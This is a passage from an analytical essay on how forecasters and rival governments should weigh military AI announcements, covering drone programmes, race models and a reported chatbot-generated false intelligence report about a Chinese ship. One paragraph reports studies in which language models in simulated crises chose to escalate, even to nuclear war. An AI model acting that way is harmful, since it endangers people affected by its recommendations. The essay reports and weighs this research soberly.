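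The Pentagon's later Drone Dominance Program should produce better evidence. Makers of small drones compete in contests called Gauntlets, and the Pentagon publishes the winners. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that after the second contest, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Because the buyer runs the test and an order follows, winning is more informative than a company's own demonstration. The 60,000 drones are still only planned, however, and given what happened with Replicator, a forecaster should wait for deliveries before counting them.

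### From the X-62A to combat drones

By contrast, the Air Force's combat drone programme has so far met or beaten its schedule. In tests of the X-62A, a converted F-16, AI software flew mock dogfights. Those tests are the best-known public evidence that such software could work, although the drones are not direct descendants of the X-62A. A forecaster in 2023 would reasonably have asked how long the software would take to reach ordinary units.

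| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI flies the X-62A against a crewed F-16 |
| April 2024 | General Atomics and Anduril win contracts to build and test combat drones |
| 2025 | Both designs begin flight tests |
| June 2026 | The Air Force orders production, four months early |
| September 2026 | An FQ-42 arrives at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada |
| Summer 2027 | Planned choice of a main software supplier |
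| End of the decade | Planned total of more than 150 aircraft |

If the schedule holds, nearly four years will pass between the first dogfights and the choice of a main software supplier. Anduril, Shield AI and RTX's Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the software, and the winner must reach the standard for initial operations by summer 2027. The aircraft are further along than the software that will fly them on missions, so their production doesn't show that the software is ready. Recent tests are encouraging. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that Shield AI's software had flown several of the drones together using tactics for combat beyond visual range.

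Four years would be fast by Pentagon standards. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Even on a special route that is supposed to take no more than five years, 18 of 40 programmes began with immature technology. These figures come from some of the costliest programmes, such as submarines and nuclear missiles, and cheap drones may well do better. A sensible forecaster would start with an estimate between four and 12 years and move it towards the official schedule as the Air Force meets each date.

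The Air Force's larger targets deserve less trust. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the new goal as a step up from recent plans. If the Air Force has 150 aircraft at the end of 2030, it will need at least 350 more within two years to meet that goal. That is possible if the factories expand, but nothing the programme has done so far shows that they can deliver at that rate.

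### Demonstrations due in July 2026

A promised event that doesn't happen in public is harder to interpret. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy to speed up its use of AI set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. They cited no source for the missed deadline, and the demonstrations may have taken place in secret.

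Suppose an outsider initially thinks the projects are equally likely to be on time or late. Suppose also that the Pentagon would publicise 60% of timely demonstrations and find something to show for 10% of late ones. The probability of silence is then 40% if the projects are on time and 90% if they are late, so after silence the outsider should lower the chance that they are on time from 50% to 31%. This drop is larger than for the missing dogfight scores because the Pentagon has good reason to publicise a success from a strategy it has promoted, and it can do so without revealing any tactics.

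### What a forecaster should ask

Forecasters want their probabilities to match what happens, so they need questions with clear answers. "Will the United States have autonomous fighters by 2028?" is a poor question because people could disagree about the answer today and still disagree in 2035. It would be better to ask whether a named unit outside the test organisation will have at least 12 of the drones by a given date, with software that can carry out a specified mission. The question should also name the source that will be used to decide the answer, since Replicator's official number is secret.

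A forecaster can practise discounting on the plans for a new American command. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets out a one-year effort to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The Pentagon is to choose a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach "Initial Operational Capability" by 1 October. The officials wrote the memo for colleagues who have to meet the deadlines, so it is probably a better guide to their real plans than a speech.

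Even so, this milestone could be misleading. A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if no law passes. The Pentagon could therefore declare the command operational in October 2027 with a smaller role than it first described. A headquarters can also open on time without any new drones. A forecaster should ask separately whether the Pentagon will declare the command operational, whether Congress will have authorised it, and how many autonomous systems its units will have received. The first is by far the most likely.

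Exercises can help settle such questions. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the combat drones were due to debut in a large exercise, Emerald Flag. Observers would learn little from the drones' participation alone, but a lot from a report on which tasks the crews stopped giving them.

### What an adversary should do

A rival government also wants an accurate estimate, but it has to decide whether to spend money on a defence, and its two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Suppose it puts the chance that a new drone works at 14%, as after the press release in the first example. Preparing a defence would cost 10, but if the drone works and the rival has not prepared, it will lose 100.

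| Choice | Loss if the drone works (14%) | Loss if it does not (86%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not prepare | 100 | 0 | 14 |

The rival should prepare even though it thinks the drone probably does not work. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability that the drone works exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it avoids, a threshold of 10% here. If the defence would prevent only 60 of the 100 in losses, the threshold rises to about 17% and the rival should wait. It should also wait if its defensive measures provoke the other side into an arms race that doubles their cost.

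An adversary may do even better to investigate first. If spies could find out for certain whether the drone works, in time to prepare and at a cost of 3, the expected loss would be 3 plus a 14% chance of spending another 10, or 4.4. Real intelligence is never certain and often late, but the calculation shows why a doubtful announcement is a better reason to watch a test range than to order a new air-defence system.

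Because the losses are unequal, a bluff can work even if it barely changes the rival's estimate. A boast that raises that estimate from 9% to 13% crosses the threshold for responding and may cost the rival a good deal of money. A state that bluffs too often loses this advantage. If only 5% of its claims turn out to be true, ignoring one has an expected loss of 5, so the rival does better to save its money.

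Outsiders can easily misread the rival's response. If the rival builds defences against a drone, it puts the chance that the drone works as claimed above its threshold for acting, which may be only 10%, so its intelligence service may still doubt the claim. A forecaster who takes the defences as confirmation, and cites them when the first state boasts again, is treating a reaction to one press release as independent evidence. Intelligence services can make a related error if they report a threat as likely because preparing for it would be prudent. It is better to state the probability and the recommended action separately.

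The drone's own users face the opposite risk. Suppose a commander gains 10 by relying on the drone if it works and loses 100 if it fails in battle. The commander should rely on it only if the chance that it works is above about 91%. The successful trial in the first example raised the estimate to 53%, which should worry a rival a great deal but is far too low for the commander to rely on the drone.

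### Discounting too much

Ignoring announcements altogether because of the Patriot and Replicator would also be a mistake. Even the press release in the example had a ratio above 1, and a few independent pieces of modest evidence can add up. People who dismissed the AlphaDogfight simulation in 2020 would have been poorly prepared for the production orders of 2026. Noah Sylvia's early doubts about Israel's targeting software likewise led him to underestimate how heavily the army relied on it.

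Discounts can also accumulate unnoticed. If an analyst, a department head and a minister each in turn halve an estimate of 80% as a precaution, the minister will act on 10%. Each of them should know whether someone has already discounted the estimate.

The harm from excessive doubt depends on who is doubting. Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. If 14% of a certain type of claim are true, someone who always says 14% will score about 0.120 on average, and a cynic who always says 5% will do only slightly worse, at about 0.129. A rival government that believed the same 5% would not prepare, and its expected loss would be 14, compared with 10 if it prepared.

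In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter warns that armed forces that expect too much of the AI they buy risk becoming overconfident and creating new weaknesses, while those that expect too little risk giving an advantage to opponents who adapt faster. The article calls for the Pentagon to employ its own technical evaluators, who would look beyond demonstrations. It also applies the same scrutiny to warnings about AI. Several studies found that language models in simulated crises often chose to escalate, even to nuclear war, but in a follow-up study described in the article, simple instructions such as "be cautious" greatly reduced this behaviour. The follow-up shows that the warnings depended on the test conditions, but because it was also a simulation, it doesn't establish how a model would behave in a real crisis.

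A forecaster can guard against discounting too much or too little by recording a probability and a date for each important announcement, along with the evidence that would change the probability. For the combat drones, a missed software deadline in summer 2027 should lower the probability that they will reach ordinary units on time. A trial in which experienced pilots are free to jam and deceive the drones, with every result reported to Congress, should raise it far more than the announcement of another first.

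## How announcements distort estimates of AI progress

A forecaster can discount an announcement correctly and still be misled when the same claim comes back from another source, a problem intelligence analysts call circular reporting. For example, the press reports one air force's boast, and a rival includes the claim in a threat assessment and asks for money to respond. The first air force can then cite the rival's spending as proof that the technology matters.

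### From a minister's figure to a fact

In September 2024 Kateryna Chernohorenko, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, gave a figure that Ukrainska Pravda reported under the headline "Ukrainian Troops Detect 12,000 Targets Weekly with Help of AI". Two years later, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) wrote in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that Ukraine's Avengers system "flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week". Their footnote names the minister, but a reader of the sentence alone would take an official's old figure for a current, established one. The sentence also omits the troops, which makes the software seem to work by itself.

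The figure would mean more than 600,000 targets a year, so the software probably flags many of the same vehicles and positions repeatedly. Nobody has shown that the figure is wrong, but a rival that took it as a count of separate targets would overrate the system.

No public evidence shows that any government has used this figure in a threat assessment or a budget request. The Soviet bomber display of 1955, by contrast, influenced both US intelligence estimates and military spending.

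| Link | Soviet bombers, from 1955 | Ukrainian target count, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Documented: a fly-past over Moscow | Documented: a deputy minister's figure |
| Retelling | Documented: American observers report an inflated count | Documented: a headline, then a research paper |
| Rival's assessment | Documented: American intelligence projects several hundred bombers | Inferred |
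| Budget | Documented: Congress votes extra money for bombers | Inferred |
| Return as confirmation | Inferred: the extra money makes the threat look established | Inferred |

A claim can also circulate within one country. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven had generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates on the first day of the Iran war, "enabling" the United States to hit more than 1,000 targets. Hundreds of coordinates would not cover more than 1,000 targets unless some served for several, so "enabling" credits the software with more than the reported number supports. By September, Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* said that Maven had drawn attention by "facilitating strikes on thousands of targets". An official seeking more money for Maven could now cite press coverage as well as the Pentagon's own testimony, although much of that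 coverage relies on what officials said. It is unknown whether anyone has done so.

### Does exaggeration feed an arms race?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, suggests that when one company announces a breakthrough, its competitors feel pressure to release something quickly and often cut short their planned safety evaluations. Extending this argument to armed forces requires assuming that rivals believe the exaggerated claim, that they spend more or take less care as a result, and that the change is hard to reverse.

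The bomber display supports the premise that rivals believe such claims, as does the Chinese military's tendency to treat AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. But governments can check claims with spies and satellites, and they know that rivals boast. In the Chinese journal articles that Bresnick collected, specialists worried about the limits of military AI. Still, a government may prepare even against a weapon it doubts, so the argument requires only that rivals consider the claim too risky to ignore.

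There is good evidence that rivals change their spending after they see a weapon work. Kempkey and colleagues studied how wars in which great powers do not fight each other directly affect the risk of larger wars. They describe such wars as laboratories where armies improve AI under conditions that no test range can reproduce. The results create "demand signals" for other states. As drones proved effective in Ukraine, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems, defences against drones, and command systems that use AI. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea also share lessons and components.

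The drones in Ukraine really did destroy tanks, so their influence shows that real capabilities drive spending, not that exaggerated ones do. Kempkey and colleagues also accept that much of the investment may have little to do with any particular war, since armed forces modernize anyway. They cite the analyst Paul Scharre, who argued in 2021 that military AI spending was growing far too slowly to count as an arms race. His spending figures are now out of date, but it is still true that two countries' budgets can both rise without either country reacting to the other.

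There are historical examples both for and against the premise that the change is hard to reverse. Lin (2026) recounts one against it in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review. The US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on an electromagnetic rail gun that officials and contractors had called revolutionary. The barrel wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. The Navy cancelled the gun in 2021 and lost the money, but had nothing else to undo.

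MIRV technology lets one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. In 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called it the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. American policymakers assumed that nobody would match their miniaturized warheads for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. The number of warheads rose sharply, and each side could hope to destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. According to Lin, this danger continues today.

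The history of MIRV strongly suggests that an arms race can be hard to reverse, but it is weak evidence that exaggeration starts one. The technology worked, and the mistake was about how long the U.S. lead would last. Laird's remark was not meant to impress Moscow, since it comes from a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser. The rail gun was easier to abandon partly because no rival had fielded one.

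Exaggeration probably adds something to a race that working weapons and an existing rivalry already drive. Kempkey and colleagues call a rise in the risk of great-power war from such a race "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". The risk depends heavily on whether AI favours the attacker, and cheap drones in Ukraine have arguably favoured the defender.

### When knowing more is dangerous

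Accurate information about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled developers who compete to be first with a powerful AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each developer has a capability and chooses a level of safety, which slows it down. The winner is the developer with the highest value of

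capability − safety

and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

Suppose two developers each have a capability anywhere from 0 to 1, and each thinks a victory by the other would be as bad as a disaster. If both know that one leads by 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without risking a loss. If it chose 0.3, the other could drop to 0.05 and win. The chance of disaster is therefore 80%. Over all possible pairs of capabilities, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%. If neither knew anything about either capability, both would choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance would be 50%. Knowing the capabilities raises the average chance of disaster because most leads are small, and developers who know the race is close cut safety to win it.

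In the same example, an announcement about a rival's capability does not raise the average risk. Developers who know only their own capability also run an average risk of 67%, because each chooses a safety level of half its capability. The extra danger comes from developers learning their own capability.

A false announcement can still do harm in a particular race. If the leader is really 0.6 ahead but a bluff by the laggard makes the lead look like 0.2, the leader will cut its safety level from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%. A boast by the leader could have the opposite effect if it persuades the laggard to give up. Economists had already modeled how laggards become discouraged in commercial races.

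In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain the pattern. This supports the idea that a rival's boast reduces caution, but unsafe development in the experiment offered a way to catch up, and participants did not have to answer to generals or voters.

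Later models change who suffers from carelessness and when rivals find out about progress. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers race through many steps, and those who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback that harms only them. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed against one careful rival, it raises the chance of winning, barring a setback, from even to nearly certain. It is therefore worth the risk unless the chance of losing everything in a setback is about half or more. This model may fit drones better than the 2016 model does, because an army that fields a faulty drone suffers many of the consequences itself.

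*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals see a company's internal progress only after a delay, when the company deploys the product. Announcements matter more under this assumption because rivals have little other evidence until then, and they may overlook progress that nobody has announced. The paper also notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how uncertainty about competitors' differing capabilities affects investment in safety.

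Other researchers question whether states need to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a view often held by supporters of racing, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. It argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, exaggerated announcements do further harm by making those benefits look larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing promotes secrecy, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if they thought they would otherwise lag behind a rival. Secrecy would also make boasts harder to check. Both papers concern AI far more powerful than the software in today's drones, so they offer little evidence about how an air force would respond to a dogfight.

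### Lower standards and sincere optimism

Exaggerated claims can reduce caution at home as well as abroad. Khlaaf and Myers West argued in April 2025 that unsubstantiated claims about AI, together with talk of an arms race with China, were leading the United States to accept lower safety standards for military systems. They say companies that want to sell AI have largely set their own risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody has to act. The US set such thresholds for nuclear power through public deliberation, even during the Cold War.

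Khlaaf and Myers West also object to what they call "manufactured metrics". Companies cite scores on general tests, such as puzzles, as evidence of broad ability, and governments treat the scores as a national advantage over China. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to be tested on each task under realistic conditions, just as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use.

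Lin describes an experimental program that developers trained to recognize surface-to-surface missiles in images showing a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, yet it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. A high score on a general test would not have revealed this problem. On the engineering scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, even the lowest recognized level of safety allows a system to fail on no more than 10% of the occasions when it is needed. The scale measures something slightly different, but a program that is wrong about three times in four falls far short of that level.

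Khlaaf and Myers West do not trace any lowered standard to a specific announcement, so the causal part of their argument is plausible but unproven. Their claim that the networks behind these models cannot solve tasks unlike those in their training data now looks too broad, but the case for realistic trials doesn't depend on it.

Lin's essay helps explain why the exaggerations persist. Many programme managers probably believe their own predictions, rather than deliberately distorting them to win funding, which researchers call "strategic misrepresentation". The American military prizes a "can-do" attitude, and a programme exists only because somebody once had encouraging results. In 1961 the US Army's research director told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the Nike Zeus missile defence. A descendant of that system opened at a single site in 1975 and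 closed within months. Outsiders cannot tell whether managers believe their optimistic forecasts, and a legislature that funds their programmes gets the same result either way.

Lin mostly chose well-known disappointments, so the essay does not show how often military technologies fail. Lin also accepts Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

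### Numbers that reward publicity

In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the number of Pentagon personnel using commercial AI tools had risen from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, pointed out that the Pentagon has about 3.5 million staff, so only about 43% used the tools.

Both percentages are correct. The number of users grew by 1.42 million, from 80,000 to 1.5 million, which is an increase of 1,775%. That percentage is large mainly because the starting number was small. If 800,000 people had already been using the tools, growth to 1.5 million would have been 88%. The share of staff who use AI rose from about 2% to 43% in six months, which is enough to show that adoption was fast for any large organization.

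None of these figures measures what the staff achieved. A person who opened a chatbot once may count the same as one who relies on it every day, and an office can raise its user count by telling people to log in. Like the token counts from the Iran war, user counts make an official who encourages use look successful whether or not the work improves.

Michael also said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. That would be 40 times as fast, but if staff then needed 50 hours to check the draft, the whole job would be less than four times as fast. Another official told a conference that the best report a team had produced in five years was written with AI, but did not identify the report. The Pentagon could test claims like this by asking readers to find errors in a mix of reports written with and without AI, before telling them which were which.

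Cameron Stanley made similar claims for Maven in September, saying that commanders now receive satellite images with marked targets in minutes instead of hours. This gain in speed is useful, but it is not evidence that commanders make better decisions.

The Pentagon's way of buying software can also reward presentation. Stanley recommended that companies use an online marketplace where a five-minute video "satisfies the competitive requirement". This saves small firms a lot of paperwork, and officials can still test a product before paying for it. But Lin warns that people absorb an animated video of a weapon more easily than a paper on its pros and cons. That gives companies a good reason to spend money on the video.

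### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes the clearest recent case of misplaced trust. The case began with a routine question to a chatbot. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

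Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write the finding up as a standard intelligence report. By the time officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation, military aircraft had taken off and armed personnel were preparing to board.

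Some coverage exaggerated the incident. CNN described a plan to intercept and board the ship, but *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) exaggerated this to a near-war in its headline and to the US having "nearly attacked" the ship in its summary. The wording had some basis, since one of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war", and a boarding could have led to shooting. But nobody reported a plan to attack.

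If CNN's account is accurate, the incident shows overtrust, meaning more reliance on a system than its reliability justifies. The analyst passed on an answer that checking the underlying intelligence could later disprove. It is less clear that the officers who prepared the boarding trusted AI too much. If they didn't know a chatbot was behind the report, they trusted its familiar format. The second use of AI made the claim look more official without adding evidence.

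The account rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that US Central Command did not immediately comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The story also does not show that official enthusiasm for AI caused the mistake, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called for an "AI-first" military that January. The tools have as many as 1.5 million users, so some serious errors are likely even if the tools are usually right, and one case is not enough to tell how common they are. CNN's finding that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information is more worrying, because it affects every unit that uses the tools. A rule that each report must state which findings came from AI, and who checked them against the original intelligence, would have given the officers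 a reason to check sooner.

### Weak claims and strong models

Public evaluations of civilian models are much better evidence of what AI can do than a press release about a drone, because outsiders can repeat many of the tests on the same models. These evaluations showed fast progress in 2026, so readers who discover that a military has exaggerated are usually wrong to conclude that AI itself is overrated.

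Disappointing military results would be common even if AI were very capable, because secure networks, old data and slow procurement hold armed forces back. Suppose such a result has a 70% chance if AI is strong and an 80% chance if it is weak. Someone who thought strong and weak AI equally likely should then lower their estimate that AI is strong only from 50% to about 47% after seeing a disappointing result. Successes such as the fast bombing of Iran are likewise weak evidence of a brilliant model.

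A model's ability and an army's effectiveness can also improve at different rates. In a hypothetical case, a strike is correct only if the software identifies the building and the file on the building's use is current. If the software is right 80% of the time and 60% of files are current, 48% of strikes will be correct. A model that is right 95% of the time raises this to 57%, while keeping the old model and bringing 90% of files up to date raises it to 72%. A more intelligent program could not have corrected the outdated file on the school in Minab unless it had access to newer evidence and somebody acted on its warning.

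Some of the more useful military AI attracts little attention. Lin describes software that monitors thousands of components on more than 3,000 US Air Force aircraft and predicts which will fail, and a system that helps early-warning satellites detect missiles sooner. Someone who judged progress by famous announcements would miss both, because neither produces a picture as striking as an empty cockpit.

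A forecaster should therefore estimate separately what the best models can do and what armed forces achieve with them. Civilian evaluations are mainly evidence for the first estimate, while deliveries, audits and realistic trials are evidence for the second. The gap between the two may last for years and then close. In 1977 government auditors criticized the plan for GPS because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. Nearly every American military vehicle and weapon that needs navigation now relies on GPS.
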